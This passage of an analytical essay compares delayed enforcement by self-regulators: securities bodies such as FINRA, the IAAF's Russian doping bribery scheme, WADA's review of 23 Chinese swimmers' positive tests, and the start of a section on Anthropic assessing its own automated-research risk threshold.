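Separation changes who can overrule the regulatory staff, but it doesn't make them better trained or less inclined to see member firms as clients. Before 1996, NASD managers asked member firms to rate the examiners who inspected them, and one executive praised a disciplinary case as good service to "our market maker customers". Regulators in a separate organization can keep thinking this way, especially if the firms they inspect still pay their salaries.

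Separation also does little about cases that nobody opens. A firm that receives a penalty can appeal, but an investor has no equivalent way to challenge an exchange that decides not to investigate. Pressure on the NASD came from economists, journalists and lawsuits. According to the SEC, the NYSE learned from federal prosecutors about one scheme by the floor brokers whose illegal trading led to the 1999 order. These outsiders shortened the delay because they could examine the evidence or press for action without the exchange's permission.

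The new boards may not last either. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. If the SEC agrees, it will undo a safeguard it helped put in place thirty years ago.

### The case for self-regulation

Even in its 1996 report, the SEC defended self-regulation. People in the industry understand complicated trading and should be able to respond quickly when something goes wrong. Their fees pay for work that would otherwise need a larger government agency, and they can hold members to ethical standards stricter than the law.

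These advantages depend on the self-regulator using them. The NYSE had the specialists on its own trading floor, yet some of its investigators did not understand the screens, and CBOE, despite its expertise, did not understand the short-selling rule. The argument about cost is stronger. FINRA and the exchanges examine thousands of firms, and the SEC would need far more staff to replace them. A government regulator would not necessarily be faster, either. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but failed to uncover it before he confessed in 2008.

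### Alpine Securities against FINRA

The most important recent challenge to this system came from a firm that thought its regulator was moving too fast. In 2019 FINRA filed a complaint against Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, a hearing panel found in March 2022 that Alpine had misused customers' funds, and FINRA ordered it to stop its violations. In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm because it had concluded that Alpine had broken that order more than 35,000 times, charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

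Alpine had already sued in October 2022, arguing that FINRA was using government power without proper government control. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. FINRA changed its rules to match the ruling.

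The court had a good reason, because a brokerage that has to close while it waits for a review may have no business left even if it wins. But customers may keep paying improper fees while the SEC decides. An interim measure short of expulsion, such as a limit on the firm's fees, could protect them.

The judges agreed about the expulsion but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, the dissenting judge objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions while they are under way. He worried about what an unsupervised regulator might do to a firm, but the same lack of supervision also makes it harder for the SEC to notice when a regulator does nothing.

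The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025. On 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the lawsuit, holding that FINRA was a private body and that the SEC supervised it sufficiently. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts. The eighth, a claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, has to go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

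InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that in June another federal appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but questioned whether such cases could go ahead without a jury. If the courts require juries, contested penalties will probably take longer to impose, and FINRA will have another reason to settle or avoid difficult cases.

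## Athletics: doping cases delayed for money

From late 2011 to early 2014, officials of the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF, now World Athletics), the world governing body for athletics, held back doping cases against leading Russian athletes, and at least one of those athletes paid for the delay. Unlike at the Chicago options exchange, investigators could trace payments for delay, through cash withdrawals, travel receipts and a bank transfer from Singapore.

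### From a blood sample to a charge

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Endurance athletes who inject it can hold a faster pace for longer. Urine tests detect injected EPO for only a few days, so athletes who time their injections well can pass.

At the end of 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the rules that most sports follow, published guidelines for another method, the athlete biological passport. A passport is a record of one athlete's blood tests over months or years. EPO raises the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. When an athlete stops injecting it, the body makes few new red cells for a while, so the share of young cells falls while haemoglobin is still high. A statistical model uses the athlete's earlier results to calculate the range in which the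 next one should fall. An earlier idea, barring anyone whose blood exceeded one fixed limit, could have kept out as many as 10% of people who weren't doping.

A result outside the range makes a passport "atypical" but doesn't prove doping, because altitude, illness, hard exercise and faulty equipment can all change blood values. Some clean athletes will also fall outside the range by chance. If one clean athlete in a thousand would exceed the limit, the IAAF could expect about two false alarms from the roughly 1,880 blood tests it took at its 2011 World Championships.

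Three experts study the athlete's biological passport, and the athlete has to explain the results only if all three consider doping likely. If the experts reject the explanation, the athlete is charged. In 2012 the IAAF sent its letters to athletes through their national federations, which also had to open the disciplinary cases, so the Russian federation was in effect judging its own Olympic team. Appeals went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Switzerland.

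People have disagreed about when blood evidence became strong enough to punish athletes. In 2015 the German broadcaster ARD and *The Sunday Times* obtained a database of more than 12,000 blood samples from 2001 to 2012, and two scientists said the IAAF could have acted on the suspicious ones. A commission appointed by WADA disagreed, finding in *The Independent Commission Report #2* (2016) that no case based on blood values alone could have succeeded before the passport existed. One of the two scientists, Michael Ashenden, conceded that a conviction would have been extremely difficult. The commission relied on WADA's own experts, and its chairman, Richard Pound, had been WADA's first president, so it was not a detached judge of anti-doping bodies. But the dispute has little bearing on the Russian cases, because by late 2011 the passport was in force and CAS had upheld its use.

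### The list of 23

In November 2011 Lamine Diack, president of the IAAF since 1999, put his personal lawyer, Habib Cissé, in charge of the Russian biological passport cases. The WADA Independent Commission knew of no other country whose cases had such a manager. On 18 November Cissé obtained a list of 23 Russian athletes with suspicious passports, and two days later he flew to Moscow. Valentin Balakhnichev, who was both president of the Russian federation and treasurer of the IAAF, admitted receiving the information there.

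One of the 23 was Liliya Shobukhova, who had won the Chicago marathon three times and the London marathon once. The dates below come from the same commission and from the IAAF Ethics Commission's *Decision Number 02/2016* (2016).

| Date | The doping case | The money |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 December 2011 | Three experts agree that doping is likely | |
| 12 January 2012 | | Shobukhova pays $190,000 in cash |
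| 12 June 2012 | The IAAF writes a letter asking her for an explanation by 26 June | |
| Mid-June 2012 | | She pays $192,000 |
| 11 July 2012 | | She pays $187,000 |
| 5 August 2012 | She starts the Olympic marathon in London but drops out | |
| 7 October 2012 | She finishes fourth in the Chicago marathon | |
| 3 December 2012 | The IAAF sets new deadlines, which pass without an answer | |
| Late March 2014 | The IAAF receives an admission with a forged signature | She gets €300,000 back |
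| April 2014 | The Russian federation suspends her | |

Alexei Melnikov, a Russian national coach, collected the money, about €450,000. He first told Shobukhova that €150,000 would take her name off the list, then asked for another €300,000 so that she could run in London. Cissé carried the June letter to Moscow, and Shobukhova never received it. In March 2014 Balakhnichev threatened her with a four-year ban instead of a two-year ban if she didn't sign an admission. She refused and asked for her money back. The refund came from Black Tidings, a Singapore company belonging to a close associate of Diack's son Papa Massata, who worked for the IAAF as a marketing consultant.

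The suspension came 28 months after the experts' agreement. The lag is a little over 21 months if counted from the deadline of 26 June 2012, on the argument that the evidence was not sufficient until she had had a chance to explain herself. But the people who wanted the delay also controlled the letter. By keeping it from her, they could postpone her explanation and therefore the date when anyone could call the evidence complete.

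In June 2012, staff in the IAAF's anti-doping department had letters ready for six Russian cases, including Shobukhova's. Cissé and the department's director, Gabriel Dollé, assured the staff that they were dealing with the cases or that the athletes would not compete. The staff then saw Shobukhova run in London, and Kaniskina, another of the six, win a medal.

Russia mostly punished lower-ranked athletes, who often accepted their bans within days, while cases against its stars took months or years. Caution can't explain delays that mainly spared the athletes most likely to win. The quick cases also made the Russian federation appear cooperative.

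Dollé also kept asking for second opinions. In December 2012 he wanted the experts to review Shobukhova's passport again, although all three had agreed a year earlier and her haemoglobin had been so high that some doctors thought it a medical emergency. Pierre-Yves Garnier, the department's senior doctor, refused to send the passport back. Dollé had said of such requests that cases had to be strong enough to survive at CAS, which is a legitimate reason for delay, but according to witnesses he always challenged the experts' opinions on Russians.

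In January 2013 the IAAF's in-house lawyer, Huw Roberts, flew to Senegal and asked Diack whether there was an agreement not to pursue the six cases. Diack said there was. Roberts offered to resign, but stayed when Diack promised to deal with the cases eventually and keep the athletes out of competition. Roberts asked again in April and July, by which time there were nine cases, and Diack made more promises. Roberts resigned in January 2014, with the cases still open. The staff who objected had no channel for reporting their concerns about Diack, the president, to anyone above him.

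The schemers also offered delays they could not deliver. After the Turkish runner Asli Alptekin won the 1,500 metres in London, Papa Massata Diack offered to end her passport case, initially asking for €650,000. He collected €35,000 in cash. Her case went ahead anyway, and when a Turkish panel cleared her, the IAAF appealed on the last day allowed.

### Sponsors, television and the Moscow championships

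The IAAF had chosen Moscow to host its most important event, the 2013 World Championships. According to the WADA Independent Commission, a $6 million problem with the Russian television rights came up around January 2012. Papa Massata Diack, Cissé and the IAAF's general secretary went to Moscow to discuss it, and Papa Massata Diack secured a $25 million sponsorship deal with VTB, a Russian bank. According to French newspapers, his father later told investigators that the suspensions had to wait until after the championships, and that losing the television and marketing rights and the athletes would have been "a catastrophe".

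The commission lacked the evidence to say that Russia had exchanged sponsorship for silence, and asked for a forensic audit. The French courts went further in 2020, with convictions that Africanews' *Son of ex-athletics chief Diack gets five years in prison for corruption* (2023) describes as being for hushing up 23 doping offences in return for Russian sponsorship contracts. DW's *Former IAAF head Diack convicted of corruption* (2020) reports that the Paris court also found that Diack had used some of the money for a Senegalese presidential campaign.

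Athletes paid €3.2 million in hush money under the scheme, according to DW's *Ex-head of World Athletics Lamine Diack dies* (2021). The VTB sponsorship contract was worth much more, and that money went to the IAAF rather than to individuals. A rule against bribery would not remove the motive to protect the sponsorship, because an honest official who took no bribes could still have believed that a scandal before Moscow would hurt the sport.

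In July 2013 Nick Davies, the IAAF's deputy general secretary, emailed Papa Massata Diack about "Russian skeletons" in the cupboard. If the guilty athletes were not competing, he wrote, "we might as well wait until the event is over to announce them". Davies later said that he had only been brainstorming and that nobody had carried out the plan. None of the nine athletes competed at the Moscow championships, though some had been on the entry lists. Delay in 2013 therefore did less harm to other competitors than it had in London, but it still spared Russia bad headlines while it was the host.

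Other payments were meant to keep employees quiet. In an email quoted by the IAAF Ethics Board (2017), Papa Massata Diack listed sums beside the names of staff, including "50 K" for Dollé. Three others named in the same correspondence denied the claims when French newspapers first reported them.

Some cases were slow for reasons other than corruption. At the end of 2011 the IAAF had 186 atypical passports, and WADA thought its anti-doping department was too small to handle them. The IAAF also insisted on preparing a full file for the whole expert panel each time, which WADA considered wasteful. In 2012 the IAAF still punished 19 athletes on passport evidence alone, more than all other anti-doping bodies combined. The backlog gave Dollé a believable excuse for delay. When WADA asked for a meeting in November 2012 because it had not heard that 161 passports were being handled properly, he replied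 that the agenda was full.

WADA got its meeting in January 2013, but the delays continued until the IAAF dismissed Dollé in September 2014. Three months later the IAAF handed its blood passports to a unit at the Montreal anti-doping laboratory. An official there reviews each passport without knowing whose it is, and sends every atypical one to an independent expert at once. The WADA Independent Commission reported that WADA had had no concerns about the passport programme since. The handover came before any new governance rules and may have shortened the lag as much as they did, because it's hard for an official to favour an athlete without knowing whose passport is under review.

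### The inquiries and the trials

Shobukhova's agent told an IAAF road-running manager, Sean Wallace-Jones, about the payments in February 2014, and Wallace-Jones complained to the IAAF's Ethics Commission in April. ARD broadcast a documentary on Russian doping that December, and WADA set up its commission. The WADA commission's first report, in November 2015, recommended banning Russian athletics for running a state-supported doping system, according to Play the Game's *Corruption 'embedded' in the IAAF*. The commission held back most of what it knew about the IAAF to avoid disrupting a French investigation, and published that part in January 2016. It found that far more IAAF staff had known about the problem than the IAAF admitted.

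A week earlier, the IAAF Ethics Commission had banned Balakhnichev, Melnikov and Papa Massata Diack for life and Dollé for five years. The bans came 21 months after the complaint. CAS confirmed the decision in August 2017, according to Doping.nl's *CAS 2016_A_4417 Valentin Balakhnichev, Alexei Melnikov & Papa Massata Diack vs IAAF*.

The criminal case took longer. France's financial prosecutor opened an inquiry on 18 August 2015, and a Paris court gave its verdict on 16 September 2020, according to the Parquet national financier's *Communiqué de presse du procureur de la République financier* (2020). The court convicted six men. It sentenced Lamine Diack to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him €500,000, as The Moscow Times' *Former Athletics Chief Guilty of Russian Doping Corruption* (2020) reports. The 42 (2020) reports that the judge did not expect Diack, then 87,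 to go to prison. Diack said he would appeal, but died in December 2021, before the appeal court ruled.

The court also sentenced Papa Massata Diack, who stayed in Senegal throughout, to five years in prison and fined him €1 million. In March 2023 an appeal court upheld his prison term, halved his fine and gave Cissé a three-year suspended sentence, according to Lamtoro News. In November 2024 France's highest court ordered a retrial for Papa Massata Diack, Sportstar reported. The Ghanaian Times' *Former IAAF chief Diack's son to have retrial* attributes this to insufficient justification in the appeal ruling and notes that World Athletics was seeking €41.2 million in compensation. The court then postponed the retrial, which also involved Cissé, to December 2025, according to Seneweb's *Russian Doping and Corruption in Athletics*.

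No criminal court punished anyone until eight years after the London Olympics. Sports bodies can cancel a doped athlete's results long afterwards and move everyone else up a place, but they can't give a clean runner the final she missed or the sponsors who might have noticed her on the podium.

### The Athletics Integrity Unit

The WADA Independent Commission advised the IAAF to separate its anti-doping work completely from its politics and business. The Athletics Integrity Unit (AIU) began work on 3 April 2017, chaired by David Howman, a barrister who had been WADA's director general for 13 years, according to Infobae's *Independent Athletics Integrity Unit is operational* (2017).

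The AIU tests athletes, investigates them and prosecutes cases. For international-level athletes, it brings the charge itself and a separate Disciplinary Tribunal hears it, so a national federation can no longer stall the case. The AIU's board also decides whether to appeal the tribunal's rulings to CAS, according to a job description from the Athletics Integrity Unit (2021). A president of World Athletics can no longer slow a case simply by assigning it to his own lawyer.

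The board has five independent voting members. World Athletics' *Integrity Unit Board* also lists two non-voting members, one from the federation's Council and the other the head of the unit. The Congress of World Athletics, where the national federations meet, appoints the five on the advice of a three-person panel. According to World Athletics' *Integrity Unit Board Appointments Panel*, the panel consists of an independent chair, a Council member and the chairman of the AIU, who is still Howman. World Athletics can't choose the members in private, but the federations whose athletes the AIU prosecutes still elect the people who oversee it, and a World Athletics Council member helps to pick the candidates.

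The AIU has taken on powerful opponents. In June 2020 it provisionally suspended two reigning world champions, the sprinters Christian Coleman and Salwa Eid Naser, over missed drug tests. Both were eventually banned, although the tribunal first cleared Naser and CAS then overturned its ruling. The AIU also charged the Russian federation with obstructing an inquiry into the high jumper Danil Lysenko. Officials had tried to excuse his missed tests with forged documents. The federation admitted the charges in 2020, and World Athletics fined it $10 million. The IAAF under Diack is unlikely to have brought such cases, but a few famous ones are weak evidence of how fast the AIU handles the rest.

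The AIU's weakness is its funding. Its board approves the unit's budget, but only within the amount that World Athletics' Executive Board allocates (Athletics Integrity Unit, 2023). World Athletics' *Athletics Integrity Unit Rules* define the funding in the same way. After its own scandal, the NYSE gave a committee of independent directors control over its regulatory budget, but in athletics the people who run the sport and sell its sponsorship still set the limit. They can't order the AIU to drop a case, but if they cut its funds, it would have fewer investigators and a longer queue, as the IAAF did in 2011.

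### When the responsible body never decides

An appeal ordinarily needs a decision to appeal against, so an anti-doping body could protect an athlete by never deciding the case. Article 13.3 of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) addresses this by letting WADA set a reasonable deadline for deciding whether an athlete broke the rules. If the body misses the deadline, WADA may appeal directly to CAS as if the body had found no violation. National and international bodies have copied the article into their own rules, including New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission and World Rugby, which applies it to itself.

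This is a default verdict, a result that a rule supplies when the decider misses a deadline. Its only purpose is to give WADA something to appeal against, though it sounds too kind to the athlete. CAS then decides whether there was a violation, so the body that missed the deadline loses control of the case. If CAS finds a violation and thinks WADA acted reasonably, that body also has to pay WADA's costs.

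But WADA has to know about the case, set the deadline and choose to appeal. The Code sets no fixed period because some investigations are much harder than others. The Code already contained the rule in 2012, when the Russian cases stalled. WADA's software did not alert it to atypical passports until that September, but by November WADA was worried about 161 of them. The WADA Independent Commission describes complaints and difficult meetings over the next two years, but no appeal of this kind. The commission also called the IAAF the "poster boy" for the passport because no other body used it as much, so WADA may have been reluctant to take the IAAF to court.

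WADA's standard for handling results also sets a time target. A body should normally finish a case, including the first hearing, within six months of notifying the athlete. The target is only a guideline, and a body risks penalties only for severe or repeated failures. Like Anthropic's 30-day deadline, the six-month period starts only when the body deciding the case acts. Nobody notified Shobukhova in 2012, so a six-month limit would never have started.

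### Suspension before the verdict

A provisional suspension, the main interim measure in sport, bars an athlete from competing while the case is open. One would have kept Shobukhova out of the London Olympics even if her case had taken years. The IAAF Ethics Commission found that Dollé had the power to impose one and never used it.

The current Code gives the director less discretion. Once experts have confirmed that a passport points to doping with a substance like EPO, the responsible body must suspend the athlete promptly after giving notice. WADA's revised *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still places provisional suspensions in its article on handling results. Even a compulsory suspension can't start until the notice goes out, so anyone who delays the notice also delays the suspension.

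Provisional suspensions do the most harm to innocent athletes, because a guilty athlete's time under suspension counts towards the later ban. In January 2023 the Australian runner Peter Bol was provisionally suspended after the first half of a urine sample appeared to contain EPO. The second half did not confirm it, and the suspension ended about a month later, by which time newspapers had reported the case around the world. The tennis player Simona Halep, provisionally suspended in October 2022, waited much longer. She had been out for 17 months when CAS reduced her ban to nine months in March 2024 and dismissed a separate charge based on her biological passport.

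Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 suspended athletes are guilty and each case takes six months. If all 100 stay suspended until their cases are decided, the five innocent athletes lose a combined 30 months of competition. If all 100 are allowed to compete, the 95 dopers compete for a combined 570 months. The loss from suspensions is much smaller, but it falls on five people who did nothing wrong, while the loss from letting dopers compete is spread across everyone who races against them. Faster hearings reduce both losses, so they are a better remedy than fewer suspensions.

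The Code therefore entitles a suspended athlete to a prompt provisional hearing or a faster final one. According to CAS, if the anti-doping body fails to pass on the athlete's request within a reasonable time, the athlete can bring it to CAS directly. Only the suspended person may appeal against a provisional suspension. Clean competitors have no similar right to demand a suspension, and they usually don't know that there is a case. They depend on the responsible body to apply the rule. The Chinese agency that handled the positive tests of 23 swimmers in 2021 suspended none of them.

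## Swimming: 23 Chinese positive tests before the Tokyo Olympics

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national meet in Shijiazhuang in the first three days of January 2021. The China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) concluded that they had eaten contaminated food, and charged none of them. WADA could have appealed to CAS but did not, and some of the 23 won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public did not learn of the positive tests until April 2024, when the *New York Times*, the German broadcaster ARD and Australia's *Daily Telegraph* reported them (Swimming World, *WADA Says 'Athletes Should Not Have Concerns' Over Chinese Doping Case*).

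WADA was the backstop here, but it had little time to appeal and almost no evidence except what CHINADA sent.

### From the laboratory to the Games

The dates below come from Eric Cottier's *Investigation Report* (2024), a review that WADA commissioned from a former Swiss prosecutor.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Days before Olympic swimming began |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | The Beijing laboratory reports 28 positive samples | 132 |
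| 16 March | CHINADA tells WADA about them | 130 |
| 31 May | CHINADA sends WADA a draft decision | 54 |
| 15 June | CHINADA issues the final decision, with no charges | 39 |
| 23 June | WADA gets access to the full file | 31 |
| 21 July | The world swimming federation withdraws an appeal it had filed a week earlier | 3 |
| 31 July | WADA closes the case | 7 days after |
| 4 August | WADA's time to appeal runs out | 11 days after |

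The laboratory reported the results 70 days after the last test. It had frozen the samples for 30 days because of a Covid-19 outbreak in Shijiazhuang, and then had to confirm 28 positives. A lawyer advising Cottier found only one comparable case with a longer gap among 68 recent CAS decisions. Cottier thought those decisions were a poor sample and did not blame the laboratory.

WADA's own slowness is harder to excuse. CHINADA wrote again on 7 April with details of its inquiry. Three weeks later the letter reached WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, marked "FYI", and he called it "very intriguing". WADA did not answer the draft decision or the reminder that followed. When the final decision arrived, two of WADA's senior scientists said it was the first they had heard of the case. WADA explained that it never comments on drafts because a national agency could quote those comments against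 WADA in a later appeal. This is a good reason not to comment, but WADA could still have asked for the evidence and looked for experts in April.

### What a verdict before the Games was worth

CHINADA did not stand to gain from delay. It told WADA it wanted a decision by mid-June so that the swimmers' eligibility would be settled before the Games began. By 9 July, 12 of the 23 were on the short list for Tokyo. Clearing them quickly protected China's team, while formal charges could have kept its swimmers out or left them competing under suspicion. But CHINADA had some reason to be honest, since WADA could see the results in its database and might have appealed.

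WADA stood to lose time, money and goodwill by appealing against 23 athletes just before the Olympics. The Olympic Movement funds about half of WADA's budget. WADA also needed China's help to make the Beijing laboratory independent of the authorities before the 2022 Winter Games. On 16 June, the day after CHINADA's decision, WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, discussed the laboratory by phone with China's vice-minister of sport, who sat on WADA's Foundation Board. The vice-minister brought up the swimmers and offered to have CHINADA answer any questions. Cottier found the call suspicious at first, but concluded from WADA's records that it had not influenced the review.

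If WADA accepted a false explanation, it risked its reputation, but only if somebody found out.

### Late, wrong or unpublished

CHINADA reached its verdict before the Games, so the verdict was not late as those in the Russian athletics cases were. But it never provisionally suspended the swimmers, which the Code normally requires for trimetazidine. CHINADA should have notified the swimmers, suspended them and let them argue for an exception. Instead, it investigated first and never notified them, and so avoided deciding whether they qualified for an exception. WADA's fact sheet *Contamination case of swimmers from China* (2024) notes that the swimmers missed no international competition between January and June because none was scheduled. But China held its Olympic trials in May, and the swimmers would have missed them if CHINADA had imposed suspensions in March and not lifted them in time.

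The verdict was legally wrong, even by WADA's account. Under the Code, a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation regardless of blame. If the food was contaminated, CHINADA should have found a violation without fault, which would have cancelled results from the January meet but left the swimmers free to go to Tokyo. WADA called this difference largely technical and decided it did not justify 23 appeals.

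It is still uncertain whether the verdict was wrong about the facts. The case for contamination rests on tiny concentrations of trimetazidine in swimmers from seven clubs who tested positive at the same time. More than two months later, investigators took 910 samples at the hotel where most of the swimmers had stayed. They found traces of the drug in a drain, an extractor hood and carts that held seasoning, but none in food, and they never found the source. Rabin estimated that a swimmer would have had to swallow "a few micrograms", which he thought was a lot for contamination.

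Xavier Declèves, a pharmacologist whom Cottier consulted, ruled out that swimmers had taken effective doses during the meet. But he could not rule out that they had stopped taking trimetazidine 5 to 11 days before the meet, and he found that the way the body processes the drug favoured neither explanation. WADA had argued that deliberate doping could not explain why some swimmers went from negative to positive within hours. Declèves disagreed, because fluid intake can dilute a sample enough to change the result.

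The hotel evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because only three of the 39 swimmers tested had stayed elsewhere. All three tested negative, but that would have happened about 6% of the time if the 23 positives had fallen at random among the 39. A doping scheme that left out those three swimmers' team would also have produced this pattern.

Still, a doping scheme would have needed swimmers from seven clubs to take similar doses and stop at about the same time. One swimmer who tested positive on all three days had tested negative on 22 December, which left only a few days to take an effective course of the drug and stop. Cottier thought this "just about possible" but highly unlikely. Contamination is probably the better explanation, but nobody has proved it.

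The secrecy was a separate failing. Since CHINADA found no violation, the Code gave WADA no basis for publishing the case, so rivals did not know about the decision and could not question it. WADA did not formally tell CHINADA or the swimmers that it had decided not to appeal. There is a reasonable argument for protecting innocent athletes from publicity. WADA's fact sheet quotes Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), as opposing public announcements when there is "no question" that the source was innocent, but WADA's own scientists had questions about the source in this case.

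### What Cottier found

Niggli contacted Cottier within days of the press reports. WADA asked him whether there was any sign of bias towards China, undue interference or other impropriety in its review, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. It did not ask him to decide whether the swimmers had doped.

Cottier found no sign of favouritism or interference, and called the decision not to appeal "indisputably reasonable". Forensic specialists from the University of Lausanne searched WADA's systems with their own keywords and concluded that he had a complete file. This makes a hidden instruction to protect China less likely, though it can't exclude an unrecorded conversation. Cottier chose not to formally interview the WADA staff who had handled the case. He also chose not to have the samples retested, although the Beijing laboratory still had them.

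Cottier was much more critical of how WADA had worked. He called its silence about CHINADA's breaches of procedure "curious" and hardly compatible with its role as guardian of the rules. He suspected that three departments had each waited for another to raise the alarm. WADA had no minutes or formal record of its decision, only overlapping email chains. Cottier called this "the non-existence of the file". He also rejected WADA's argument that the weeks before an Olympics are busy, since a heavy workload is no reason to treat a case differently.

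Cottier's *Summary Report* (2024), which came out first, contained the same two conclusions but little of this criticism. An outsider who read only that version would have thought better of WADA than the full report justified.

### The critics and WADA's answer

USADA led the criticism. It said the swimmers should have been suspended and named, and called WADA's inaction "a devastating stab in the back of clean athletes", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese swimmers who competed in Tokyo Olympics failed doping tests* (2024). In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*, Tygart asked for a new inquiry, with neutral third parties choosing the investigator and the scope.

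USADA also objected that Cottier had left out intelligence about Chinese swimmers that WADA received in the summer of 2021. It said he had also left out an inquiry, closed in 2020, into a whistleblower's account of systematic doping with trimetazidine in China. If accurate, that account would weaken the argument that swimmers from seven clubs were unlikely to dope in the same way. But it concerned events many years earlier and doesn't prove what happened in Shijiazhuang.

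USADA has its own interests, because American swimmers compete with Chinese ones for medals. Teitler, the legal director of the Dutch doping authority, has less at stake. *White Paper Decision Chinese Swimmers World Anti-Doping Code* (Teitler, 2024) argued that nobody had enforced the Code and that WADA had treated trimetazidine as a known food contaminant when it wasn't one. WADA had pointed to earlier group cases that ended without violations, including one involving 109 young footballers at a 2011 tournament in Mexico. Most of those cases involved clenbuterol, which farmers in some countries give to livestock. Cottier confirmed that no earlier group case had involved trimetazidine.

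WADA replied that it had no evidence to refute the contamination theory, and that CAS would probably not have ruled before 2022. It also said that it had offered to interview the source and reconsider the case when USADA passed on a tip in 2023, but that USADA never answered.

The two sides disagree partly about who had the burden of proof. Cottier reasoned that to win an appeal, WADA needed an alternative explanation at least as plausible as contamination. His legal adviser stressed that the Code requires athletes to show that their innocent explanation is more likely than not. WADA's chances may therefore have been somewhat better than Cottier thought, although the circumstances would still have helped the swimmers.

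### Withheld money and new rules

The US government, which owes WADA more than any other country does, stopped paying. The dispute is also about how WADA handled Russia's doping scandal in 2016. Mile. A Minute.'s *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts the unpaid dues for 2024, 2025 and 2026 at $11.4 million. President Biden's administration withheld the first payment and President Trump's the next two. Front Office Sports' *U.S. Government Didn't Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency* reports that the US lost its seats on WADA's governing bodies under WADA's rules on non-payment.

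The 2026 dues alone, almost $4 million, equal about 7% of WADA's budget for 2027. Because the Olympic Movement matches what governments pay, the loss could double. WADA has already cut research funding and left jobs vacant, though its budget is set to rise by 8.5% in 2027. In February 2026 it rejected an American demand for an audit, and its president, Witold Bańka, called WADA "financially very stable", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*. By November its chief operating officer was warning that the consequences of a continued shortfall "could be severe".

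WADA considered retaliating against governments that withhold their dues. *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion, Area of Conflict with U.S* (2026) describes a proposal to ban those governments' officials from sporting events, even in their own countries. WADA's Executive Committee put off a decision.

The case also led to internal changes. According to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024), a working group based recommendations on Cottier's findings and those of a separate review for the swimming federation, and the Executive Committee approved the recommendations unanimously.

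From January 2027, a host country's anti-doping agency will no longer plan the tests at an Olympics or choose which athletes to test. Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026) reports that the US government objected to the rule's cost and the difficulties it would create for the 2028 Los Angeles Games. The rule removes one conflict of interest, but it would not have affected the 2021 cases, because Shijiazhuang was a domestic meet and national agencies will still judge cases from their own tests.

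### Appealing on someone else's evidence

CHINADA chose which swimmers to question, and Chinese authorities inspected the hotel. When WADA asked in late July exactly where the traces had been, CHINADA could add little, because the kitchen had long since emptied and refilled its containers. WADA could still check CHINADA's reasoning, but it could no longer collect the evidence that might have contradicted it. WADA would have had a better chance of collecting that evidence in March, when it first heard of the case, though China's travel restrictions would have made an inspection difficult.

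WADA also could not suspend the swimmers itself, and CHINADA never made a formal decision about suspension that WADA could appeal. WADA did have a decision to challenge in the case of the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva at the 2022 Winter Olympics. She had also tested positive for trimetazidine, and Russia's agency suspended her and then lifted the suspension. CAS heard the challenge during the Games and ruled within a week, letting her skate. A full appeal usually takes 6 to 18 months, so it could not have gotten the swimmers' cases a hearing during the Tokyo Games.

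A second body with the right to appeal added little protection. The swimming federation, then called FINA and now World Aquatics, filed its appeal only to keep its options open, and asked WADA what it intended to do. Its executive director told Cottier that the federation almost never appealed against a national agency unless WADA did too. Both bodies relied on the same file from CHINADA, and their scientists discussed the case together before either body had decided.

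WADA's funding also creates a risk, although Cottier found no evidence that money influenced this case. Governments and the Olympic Movement pay for WADA, and both have an interest in which athletes can compete. The US withheld its dues because it thought WADA had been too lenient with the Chinese swimmers. Another government could withhold dues because it thought WADA had been too strict with its own athletes.

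## Anthropic: the automated-research threshold in 2026

Anthropic writes its own threshold for automated research, gathers the evidence and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, depends on Anthropic for evidence and has no court to appeal to. WADA was similarly dependent when it could judge the Chinese swimmers only on the evidence that China's agency sent it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an early version of the threshold. In August it decided that a rewritten version had not yet been crossed. In November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it decided that the rewritten threshold had been crossed.

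### What it takes to cross

Anthropic set the threshold to catch the start of a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help even more. Such a loop could lead to every other kind of dangerous ability sooner than anyone had prepared for.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, probably in part because of automated research.

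Anthropic measures "twice as fast" against two baselines. Progress must be double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just hiring or extra computing power, must plausibly explain much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

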